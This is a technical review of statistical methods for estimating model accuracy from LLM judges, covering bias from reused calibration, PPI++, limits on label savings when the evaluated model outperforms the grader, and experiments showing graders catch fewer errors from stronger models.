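Ameur and colleagues compared reusing a judge's measured error rates with collecting fresh labels, in a partly simulated evaluation of four AI agents. They used the exact error rates for the calibration data in the Rogan-Gladen correction, so any remaining error came from applying those rates beyond that data. The corrected estimate of one agent's success rate was off by 24.5 points on average. The correction's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Estimators in the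 same family as PPI++, using labels from a random sample of each agent's own attempts, had an average error below 0.3 points for every agent. The researchers made the judge's accuracy vary with the kind of attempt, so the results show how much error such variation can cause, but the accuracy of real judges may vary less.

### Why sharing a calibration multiplies the error

Could PPI++ simply borrow labels from an older model? Fiedler, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it then becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction. Call the older, labelled model C and the new one A. The estimate for A would be

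accuracy of A = accuracy of C + λ × (raw score of A − raw score of C)

Under calibration invariance, the raw difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J, so λ is fixed at 1/J to undo the shrinkage. The expression then simplifies to the Rogan-Gladen formula. In the invented example, it again gives 0.40 + (0.88 − 0.48) / 0.70 ≈ 0.97.

The factor 1/J comes from the measurement, so no choice of estimator avoids it. It enlarges any part of the raw difference caused by the grader treating the two models differently, multiplying that part by 1.4 when J is 0.7 and by 5 when J is 0.2. It also increases sampling error, with the test-set part of the variance rising with 1/J² and the calibration part with 1/J⁴.

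With λ set to 1, the borrowed estimate in the example would be 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, which is correct only because the grader happens to overstate both models' scores by 8 points. If the grader's error rates had stayed the same, the strong model's raw score would have been 0.76, and this method would have given 0.68, while Rogan-Gladen gave the correct 0.80. Both methods use the same old labels and the same new raw score, so we can't tell from those data which estimate is right.

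Fiedler simulated comparisons in which one model was truly 5 points better than the other. In one series, J differed between the models by just 0.05. The intervals from a shared correction missed the true gap too often even at moderate J, and more often as J fell. In another series, J was 0.3 for the first model and rose step by step for the second. By the time the difference reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw score, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Intervals from PPI++ with labels on each model's own outputs contained the true gap close to the nominal 95% of the time.

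### Two real models, four subjects

Fiedler then tested the methods on the MMLU-Pro comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 mentioned earlier. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference verdicts came from the answer key. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only the labels for Qwen 2.5, treating it as an established model and Gemma 3 as a new model without labels.

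In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, with 76.6% correct against 71.8%. The estimates of its lead, with Mistral Large as judge, were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
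| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The raw scores favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled the error, with an interval far from zero. It put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.094 on Gemma 3's answers, hardly better than chance, and 0.382 on Qwen 2.5's. Most of that gap was in sensitivity, since the judge accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Specificity was poor for both, at 40% for Qwen 2.5 and 35% for Gemma 3. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern, and the shared correction gave an estimate of −0.218.

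PPI++ identified the right winner but estimated its lead at three times the actual size. The overestimate was almost the same with both judges, which suggests an unlucky split of the questions into labelled and test sets. When J is close to zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the expert labels, so anything unusual about those labels carries over into its estimate.

Some of the judge's apparent errors may be correct verdicts. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key covers only the final letter. If Gemma 3 often reached the right letter with thin or faulty reasoning, the judge was right to reject those answers, and its measured sensitivity is low because the key used a different criterion. The correction goes wrong whether or not the errors are real, but this mismatch would depend more on how a model explains itself than on how capable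 it is.

Gemma 3 was slightly more accurate than the other model in all four subjects that Fiedler tested (mathematics, biology, law and engineering), and J was lower for Gemma 3 with both judges in every subject. This pattern would fit a trend with capability, but all eight results compare the same two models, so any peculiarity of Gemma 3's writing would affect each of them. The difference in J was clearly larger than chance only in biology. A comparison of two models can show that calibration invariance fails, but not that it fails because one model is stronger.

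### When the diagnostics look acceptable

Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected score: J should be reasonably high for each model, and the difference in J between the models (ΔJ) should be small compared with its uncertainty. In biology, both checks gave a clear warning.

In mathematics, the 95% intervals for ΔJ included zero with both judges, so an evaluator could reasonably have assumed calibration invariance. With Mistral Large, J was 0.397 for Gemma 3 and 0.516 for Qwen 2.5, and the interval ran from −0.253 to +0.016. With Gemma 4 31B, J was 0.642 and 0.671, and the interval ran from −0.140 to +0.082. Yet the shared correction gave Qwen 2.5, which was nearly tied with Gemma 3, a false lead of 8.9 points with Mistral Large, as described earlier, and 5.7 points with Gemma 4 31B. The intervals for both leads excluded a tie. The bias formula attributes about 5.4 points of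 the error with Mistral Large to the mismatch in J and specificity. PPI++ put the difference between the models at about −1 point with either judge, and its intervals included the true value.

Part of the problem is that ΔJ is hard to estimate precisely. Fiedler had roughly 430 labelled mathematics answers per model, more than many validation studies collect, and ΔJ was still uncertain by about 13 points either way. An interval that includes zero can easily also include a mismatch large enough to determine which model wins a close comparison.

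ΔJ can also miss changes in a grader, because J adds sensitivity and specificity. If a grader becomes more lenient on a new model, so that sensitivity rises by 0.15 and specificity falls by 0.15, ΔJ is exactly zero. Yet by the bias formula, the carried-over correction is wrong by 0.15/J whatever the model's accuracy, which is 21 points if J is 0.7. A similar shift occurred in engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was 64% on Gemma 3's answers and 80% on Qwen 2.5's, a difference well beyond chance. Sensitivity moved slightly the other way and the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction turned a true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8. Even in the mathematics case, Mistral Large's sensitivity differed clearly between the models, at 89% and 95%. Evaluators should therefore compare the two rates separately, and Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both.

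A comparison can look right by accident. On the law questions, Gemma 3 got 33% right and Qwen 2.5 got 31%, but Mistral Large, the grader, accepted 72% and 70% of their answers. The raw difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly the true one, although each raw score was more than twice the model's true accuracy.

All these checks require expert labels on the new model's outputs, which a shared calibration was supposed to make unnecessary. An evaluator who has those labels can run PPI++ directly. Sharing a calibration makes more sense once someone has found the judge's error rates to be stable across several models, but they may still differ on the next one.

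### Matching outputs instead of models

A weaker assumption is that the grader's error rates are stable within groups of similar outputs. A stronger model may write longer answers, but perhaps the grader's error rates on long answers are the same whichever model wrote them. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, and correcting within each group.

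Measuring a grader's error rates separately for each type of attempt takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues sorted simulated agent attempts into 48 groups by length, type of task and amount of tool use, and used a group's error rates only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, the groups that qualified covered only 21% of the new agent's attempts. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, but the average error of the estimate was still 7.7 points. Having experts label a random 12% of the new agent's own attempts reduced the error to about 2 points.

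When a group of attempts has no labels, the calibration doesn't cover it, and the data alone can't determine its success rate. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range of possible rates. In one of their examples, 20% of an agent's attempts fell in groups without labels. The agent's overall success rate would be 44.5% if all of these failed and 64.5% if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from the short attempts gave 43.1%, which is below the 44.5% minimum.

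### Estimates that need only bounds

Evaluators who can't measure a grader's error rates on a new model may still be able to say how bad they could be. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what follows from that. Suppose sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b. Then the accuracy lies between

(p + b − 1) / b and p / a

The grader accepted 88% of the strong model's outputs and rejected 12%. If it rejects at least 40% of wrong outputs, then at most 0.12 / 0.40 = 30% of outputs are wrong, so the model's accuracy is at least 70%. If it accepts at least 90% of correct outputs, the accuracy is at most 0.88 / 0.90, or about 98%.

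The resulting interval, 70% to 98%, contains the true 80%. Grading more outputs would not narrow it, and Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, no method can narrow it without further information. They also prove that with no outside information about the grader, its verdicts are compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%. That range stays the same if we assume only that the grader accepts correct outputs at least as often as incorrect ones.

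Wide intervals can still show that one model is better than another. With the same bounds, the weak model's accuracy lies between 0 and 53%, so the strong model is certainly better. Two models a few points apart would have overlapping intervals, so the grader couldn't rank them. The lower limit also gets closer to the raw score as the raw score rises. If the grader accepted 97% of a model's outputs, the same bound on specificity would imply an accuracy of at least 92.5%. Using several graders can also narrow the interval, if evaluators have bounds for each one. In Chen and colleagues' application to toxic comments, recording which verdict each of three language models gave, instead of just counting votes, roughly halved the interval's width.

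Epidemiologists have faced the same problem with new diseases. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) treats the accuracy of early COVID-19 tests as unknown and possibly changing, and derives limits on how many people were infected. Those limits were enough to contradict some of the bolder speculation of the time.

Bounds taken from the weak model may not hold for the strong one. If the evaluators had used the weak model's specificity of 0.80 as the minimum for the strong model, the interval would have been 85% to 98%, which is narrower and wrong. A bound is safer than a point estimate only if it allows for the worst the grader might do on the new model. A few labeled outputs from that model or a set of planted errors would support such a bound better than an old accuracy figure.

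*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) uses bounds instead to make an estimate less variable when expert labels are scarce. The method finds the most likely failure rate while keeping the judge's error rates within limits taken from labels on the evaluated model itself. On real data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and by up to about 30% when the outputs were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels. The paper's analysis also shows that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values can still give a better estimate than leaving them unconstrained when there is little data, because the estimate varies less. As the data grow, the variation disappears but the bias remains, so the unconstrained estimate eventually becomes more accurate.

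## Statistical theory: limits when the evaluated model is better than the grader

Expert labels on a new model's own outputs avoid the bias of an old calibration, but they are expensive. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a grader can save at most half of these labels when the evaluated model is better at the task than the grader.

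### When better models get lower scores

Suppose a language model grades a test of ten yes-or-no questions by answering them itself and marking any answer that differs from its own as wrong. It gets questions 1 to 6 right and the other four wrong. Models A, B and C also get the first six right, along with some of the last four.

| | Questions answered correctly | True score | Score from the grader |
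|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 1–6 | 6 | 10 |
| Model A | 1–7 | 7 | 9 |
| Model B | 1–9 | 9 | 7 |
| Model C | 1–10 | 10 | 6 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that if every model is right wherever the grader is right, grading on two-option questions ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. A model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the grader gets wrong. Where both are wrong, they give the same answer, and the model gains a point. The condition has some empirical support, since Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work which found that when one real classifier beats another, it mostly gets the same items right, plus some others.

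With more than two options, the effect is weaker because two wrong answers can differ. If the grader and the models never gave the same wrong answer, A, B and C would all score 6. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They graded the ten best models of July 2024 against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% right. The ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

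A grader with a high error rate can still rank models accurately. The researchers also simulated a grader that gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly because its errors were unrelated to which questions the models found hard.

### How much bias a given agreement allows

A grader that reads a model's reasoning may recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced, so evaluators usually report its agreement with experts instead of its accuracy at answering the questions itself. If agreement is r, the grader and the experts differ on a share 1 − r of the outputs. The raw score can be too high by as much as 1 − r, if the grader wrongly accepted all of these outputs, or too low by the same amount, if it wrongly rejected them all. So even if agreement is the same for two models, their raw scores are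 guaranteed to rank them correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

For the MKA grader, which has 96.2% agreement, that is 7.6 points, but the four models on the benchmark are within 4 points of each other. To rank two models that are 2 points apart, a grader would need agreement above 99% on each.

This is a worst case. The MKA grader's raw score is only about one point too high on average across several models, though the error could differ between models.

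When a model is very strong, grading errors can lower its score by more than they can raise it. Suppose a model gets 97 of 100 outputs right and the grader agrees with the experts on 90. The grader can wrongly accept at most three outputs, so at least seven of its ten errors must be rejections of correct ones. The model's score will therefore be between 87 and 93. By the same arithmetic, a grader that makes more than twice as many mistakes as the model always understates the model's accuracy.

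### From correlation to saved labels

How much precision a grader adds to prediction-powered inference (PPI) depends on the correlation, ρ, between the grader's verdicts and the experts', counting each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0. If the grader scores an unlimited number of outputs, one expert label does the work of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a grader. For verdicts of this kind,

ρ² = J² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / [p × (1 − p)]

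where p is again the raw score. In the invented example from the previous section, the grader had 84% agreement on both the weak and the strong model. On the weak model, ρ² is 0.47, so 100 labels do the work of 189. On the strong model, it is 0.19, and they do the work of only 123.

High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a grader will reduce the number of expert labels needed. If a model is 95% accurate and a grader accepts a random 95% of its outputs, the grader agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time, and its average acceptance rate equals the model's accuracy. But its verdicts have zero correlation with the experts', so they save no labels. The correlation can be nearly this low for real judges. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same chatbot answer as people did in 68% of comparisons, but the correlation was only 0.18. By the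 formula, 100 human labels combined with GPT-5.2's verdicts would give about the same precision as 103 human labels alone.

A cleverer estimator wouldn't help much. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat the tuned version of PPI if it has only a random sample of labels and the grader's accept-or-reject verdicts. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the same limit for large samples in a different way, and their result also covers methods whose bias disappears only as the sample grows. They also show that even untuned PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use the same labels.

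### The factor-of-two limit

By the main theorem, if agreement is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy, ρ² is at most one half. Using the grader can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

Suppose a model produces 950 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones, and the grader misjudges 50 of the 1,000. The grader's verdicts are most useful if it rejects all 50 wrong outputs and its mistakes are all rejections of correct ones. Even then, a rejected output is as likely to be right as wrong. This uncertainty leaves slightly more than half of the original variance, so 100 labels combined with the grader's verdicts give about the same precision as 190 labels alone. If the grader made 100 mistakes instead of 50, those 100 labels would be equivalent to at most 143. The ratio approaches two only when the model's accuracy and the grader's agreement with the labels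 are both close to 100%.

If a model is right 90% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 860 expert labels. A grader that makes as many mistakes as the model could reduce this to 480 at best, a factor of 1.8, even if it scored a million outputs. In the ten-question test, where the model is right on every question the grader gets right, the grader could reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most 1.125, to about 770. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a sample-size calculation for studies that combine human and LLM ratings, based on how well the LLM's ratings predict the human ones.

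The limit rises if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes, the limit is 2/ε, so a grader that makes half as many could make each label worth up to four.

### The original checks on real models

Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor by which an automated grader could at most reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed, using several models that were current in 2024. On MMLU, the graders were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and each graded a model's answers by comparing them with its own. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B.

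On MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never passed it. Dorner and colleagues also reviewed earlier applications of PPI to language models and found that the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

A grader can convey more information by giving a probability than by accepting or rejecting an answer. The researchers tested this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the grader. Using probabilities always increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for models slightly weaker than the grader. It rose just above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the grader. The researchers also proved a version of the factor-of-two limit for PPI with probabilities.

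All these models are now obsolete, but the theorem still holds because it is an algebraic result. Whether it applies to a current evaluation depends on how the grader's agreement compares with the new model's accuracy.

### Which grading tasks meet the condition

Dorner and colleagues were considering tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do. Two-option classification is an exact example, since a grader that compares answers agrees with the truth as often as it is right itself. Exam questions graded without an answer key are often similar. In the MMLU-Pro comparison from the previous section, Gemma 3 got 77% of the biology questions right, but when Mistral Large graded its answers, the grades matched the answer key only about 66% of the time. With a J of 0.094, 100 labels plus the grader would give about as precise an estimate as 101 labels alone. The limit also applies to human graders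 who are less accurate than the model, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers.

A more current case is reviewing code without running it. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three language models judge fixes for real software problems and compared their verdicts with automated tests. The best of the 35 coding agents solved 78% of the problems. If the judges made errors on that agent's fixes at their median rates across all the agents, they would agree with the tests on 74% to 78% of the fixes, about as often as the agent is right. By the formula above, adding the judges' verdicts to 100 test results would then be only as useful as having 105 to 113 test results. These figures are rough because the judges' error rates for the best agent may differ from the median.

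The condition fails where judging is much easier than doing, as when a computer checks a formal proof. It can also fail when experts have already done much of the work, as in MKA, where the rubric gives the grader the expected values. The grader there makes about a ninth as many mistakes as the models do. If each criterion counted as an independent item, one expert label used with the grader would be as useful as about six without it.

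This advantage shrinks as models improve. If a model satisfied 95% of MKA's criteria, the factor would fall from six to 2.7 even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, because the grader would have fewer wrong outputs to identify. If the grader also missed half of the remaining errors, as in the hypothetical case in the first section, the factor would be 1.3. A grader can therefore fall under the limit without becoming less accurate, once models approach a perfect score on the benchmark.

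Graders usually save even less labelling when comparing two versions of a model. The versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. The grader's errors on the two versions cancel only if they also occur on the same tasks. On AgentRewardBench's web-browsing attempts, Li found an average factor of 1.64 for a single success rate but 1.30 for the difference between two agents. In the coding study, adding the judges' verdicts to labels for both versions on 80 tasks narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, about as much as 11% more labels would.

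### Choosing which outputs to label

The theorem assumes that evaluators pick outputs for labelling uniformly at random. They can do better if they know where the grader is likely to be wrong.

One way is to divide the tasks into groups beforehand, such as subjects, and sample and tune the correction within each group, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) proposes. A grader that is worse than the model overall may be better in some subjects, so the limit needn't hold in every group. Dorner and colleagues looked for such cases among MMLU's 57 subjects. The factor was below two in every subject when GPT-4 graded two stronger models. With the roles reversed, it exceeded two in six subjects with one of the stronger models as grader and in one subject with the other.

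More recent results are also modest. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports confidence intervals 16% to 20% narrower than with labels alone on R-Judge, a collection of AI agents' records labelled for safety. This is equivalent to increasing the number of labels by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. Grouping by type of application did slightly better than the other methods. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), a smaller model guided the choice of questions for a larger one, and 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random, a factor of 1.4.

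Active labelling sets a separate probability of expert review for each output, higher where the grader seems less certain. Weighting each expert label by the inverse of its review probability keeps the estimate unbiased. In principle, this can reduce the number of expert labels needed by far more than a factor of two, because an evaluator who knew exactly which verdicts were wrong would need labels only for those.

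In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) achieved more than a twofold saving in one experiment, estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in chatbot comparisons with about 40% of the usual budget. But the expert labels came from another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the researchers had trained the grader to predict its verdicts. They had also set up the labelling rule with data from other model comparisons, and the gains were smaller when they used the first 200 labels instead. With human labels on a question-answering task, choosing which outputs to label by the grader's uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing at random.

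Right-or-wrong scores make active labelling harder, because an accurate grader's errors are rare and their probability varies little across outputs. A stronger model may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, which the grader may misjudge with high confidence. The inverse weights would still prevent bias, but the estimate could be less precise than if the outputs to label were chosen at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies adaptive selection to choosing which two models people compare next. Its intervals remain valid even if its model of people's preferences is wrong.

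Evaluators can also try to raise the correlation by adapting the judge to human ratings. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) reports that this made 100 labels worth about 139. The unadapted judge added 2% on one of the two tasks and lost 40% on the other. These figures exclude the labels used to adapt the judge.

The theorem also assumes an unbiased estimator. Shen and colleagues found that a slightly biased one can be more accurate when labels are scarce, but they used labels on the evaluated model itself. Borrowing information from weaker models is riskier. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests methods that estimate a model's benchmark score from a tenth of the questions, using patterns in other models' results. When fitted to weaker models and applied to the top 30%, all but one of these methods did worse than the plain average over a random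 sample of questions. The exception, AIPW, is closely related to PPI and corrects its predictions using the new model's own results.

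## Experiments that pair graders with models of different strength

Only experiments can show whether a grader's sensitivity and specificity change when a stronger model writes the answers, because statistical theory just shows what happens if they do. Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 found different error rates on the two models, but two models are too few to tell whether strength caused the difference. A better test has many graders mark the answers of many models, from weak to strong, on the same problems.

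### Fifteen models grade one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, paired graders with models of different strength, using GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 15 models answered the problems and graded all 15 models' answers. The set contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language reasoning problems. All had known answers, which the researchers used to check the grades but did not show to the graders. A grader read the question and the solution, wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

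Weak models get many easy problems wrong, while strong ones fail mostly on hard problems, so if all the wrong answers were pooled, a drop in specificity could come from the problems rather than the solutions. To avoid this, the researchers had every model answer every problem 64 times, then measured specificity only on problems that all 15 models got wrong at least once, and sensitivity only on problems that all 15 got right at least once. They drew one response per model from each problem, so that each problem had the same weight in every model's figure, and averaged the results over eight such draws.

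As the evaluated model got stronger, sensitivity, which was mostly above 0.7, rose towards 1, while specificity fell in all three areas and for nearly every grader. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. This drop is steeper than in the earlier hypothetical example, where reusing the weak model's error rates roughly doubled the overestimate of the strong model's accuracy.

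Comparing models on the same problems may not match the kinds of mistakes they make. A weak model may have failed a problem 60 times out of 64 and a strong one only once, and a rare slip may be a different kind of mistake from a habitual one. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the fall in specificity. Where the key is wrong, a strong model will often give the right answer and be marked wrong, and a grader that accepts that answer will have a lower measured specificity. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak model's. Zhou and colleagues rechecked answers to find correct ones in an unexpected format, but that doesn't fix a faulty key, so it is unclear how much of the fall key errors explain.

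### Why strong models' mistakes get through

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-72B graded two wrong solutions to the same problem and caught the error in only one. The task was to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random get an even sum, which is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that the sum is odd when exactly one person picks 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o overlooked the case in which both people pick 2, but did everything else correctly and arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had found the right answer when grading Llama-3.1-8B's.

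Zhou and colleagues found the same difference on a larger scale. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The stronger the model, the fewer of its wrong solutions had any of these flaws. A strong model more often makes a mistake early and then reasons from it consistently, so nothing later looks odd. But GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model, and it may have overlooked errors in the stronger models' solutions for the same reason the graders did.

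*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common failures in cases where graders accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes the grader repeated the faulty step and agreed with it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it. Both seem more likely when the rest of the proof is well written.

A grader may also recognise an error that it wouldn't have found itself. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this on research-level proofs with gpt-oss-120b, an open model chosen because it was weak for the task. They measured the chance that the grader gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would give 0.5. The grader scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs, and 0.90 when it was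 given one suspected error at a time and had to decide whether that error invalidated the proof. These are different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure only the difficulty of finding errors, but it fits the view that graders miss a strong model's errors mainly because nothing draws attention to them.

### Harder problems and stronger graders

Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of the 15 models. As problems got easier, graders became steadily better at recognising correct answers (sensitivity), but their ability to catch wrong ones (specificity) showed no consistent trend. The strength of the evaluated model, by contrast, mainly affects specificity.

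Harder problems lower sensitivity because graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. In one case, it described a puzzle about coloured balls correctly but calculated the probability as 1/5, so it rejected the correct answer, 1/3.

Evaluators often introduce a harder benchmark and a stronger model at the same time. The harder problems would make the grader reject more correct answers, and the stronger model would make it accept more wrong ones. These errors push the raw score in opposite directions, so the score could look plausible even though both errors lower Youden's J.

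Does a better grader solve this? Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (1 + J)/2. Over all problems, it rose almost in a straight line with the grader's own success rate on them. But this overall trend hides large differences between levels of difficulty:

- On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were steadily better graders.
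- On hard ones, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, or a J of 0.3. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they graded almost equally well.
- On the easiest ones, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. Solving ability no longer showed which was the better grader.

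Graders did worse than chance on hard language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three possible answers. If a grader checks solutions against its own answer, and that answer is always wrong, it will reject every correct solution and accept any wrong one that gives the same answer.

The stronger grader, GPT-4o, also had less of an advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as the evaluated model improved, because both graders caught fewer errors. When they graded language-reasoning answers from the strongest model in the comparison, both rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did.

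The appendices report tests of whether these patterns depend on the choice of grader. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict also had lower specificity when grading stronger models, though the decline was apparently less steep. Unlike the other graders, they caught more errors on easier problems. Qwen3-235B, about three times the size of the largest model in the main experiment, had the same decline in specificity in mathematics. So did Qwen2.5-72B with two other grading prompts, one of which included an instruction to solve the problem first.

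### Two studies that seem to disagree

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives a grader two answers to the same difficult question, one right and one wrong, both written by the same model. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on pairs it had written itself, as Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest. If a strong model's wrong answers are as convincing as its right ones, a grader will tend to accept both when it sees them separately and choose almost at random when it sees them together. *JudgeBench* also found that models that were better at solving these problems were better at judging answers to them, but it wasn't designed to compare answers from strong models with answers from weak ones.

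Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, seem to report the opposite of Zhou and colleagues. They had language models grade answers to trivia questions and found that the graders distinguished well among the better models but badly among the poorer ones.

One likely reason is that Thakur and colleagues gave the graders reference answers, so grading mostly meant matching a short reply to a known one. The replies contained no long arguments in which a grader could miss an early mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of graders used to train models, makes a similar distinction. It concludes that trained graders and models grading their own work lose accuracy as the evaluated model changes, but treats the same loss as only a hypothesis for graders with reference answers.

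A grader can also rank two models correctly while missing many of their errors. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers from every model, and two weak models are right 30% and 25% of the time. If the grader accepts 15% of the first model's wrong answers and 20% of the second's, both score 37.5%, even though the first model is better. Now suppose two strong models are right 90% and 85% of the time, and the grader accepts 50% and 55% of their wrong answers. They score 86% and about 85%, which is still the right order. The grader is far worse at catching the strong models' errors, but those errors are so few that a 5-point difference in leniency doesn't change the ranking. Correct rankings of strong models are therefore compatible with the fall in specificity, and they don't show that the grader would notice a strong model's mistakes.

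### Proofs from frontier models

The strongest models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment are much weaker than those of late 2026. Graders can be tested on stronger models' mathematical proofs, but experts must supply the reference verdicts because a proof often has no final answer to check against.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. They found 42% of the steps wrong. The researchers then tested 29 graders. They summarise each grader's sensitivity and specificity by two kinds of average, from which one can work back to the rates themselves, taking the higher one as sensitivity:

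| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 0.67 |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 0.12 |

The weaker graders accept nearly everything, so graders differ almost entirely in specificity. But GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps in proofs by some of the best models of its time. Qwen2.5-72B's 17% on Qwen3-32B is therefore not a general limit, and a grader about as strong as the models it evaluates can do much better.

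Pandit and colleagues also split the results by evaluated model, using those three models as graders. All three caught errors most easily in the proofs of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's proofs, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini. Sensitivity also varied, with Gemini accepting 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. A model's writing style, or its similarity to the grader, can thus matter as much as a modest difference in strength.

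The paper offers some grounds for optimism, since each model graded a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a grader that accepts every step already agrees with the experts on all the correct ones. A model only has to reject a few more wrong steps than correct ones to do better.

Google's IMO-GradingBench tests the harder task of grading a proof without a reference solution or marking scheme. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 expert-marked solutions in four roughly equal classes, from correct to incorrect. The best grader, o3, chose the right class 54% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

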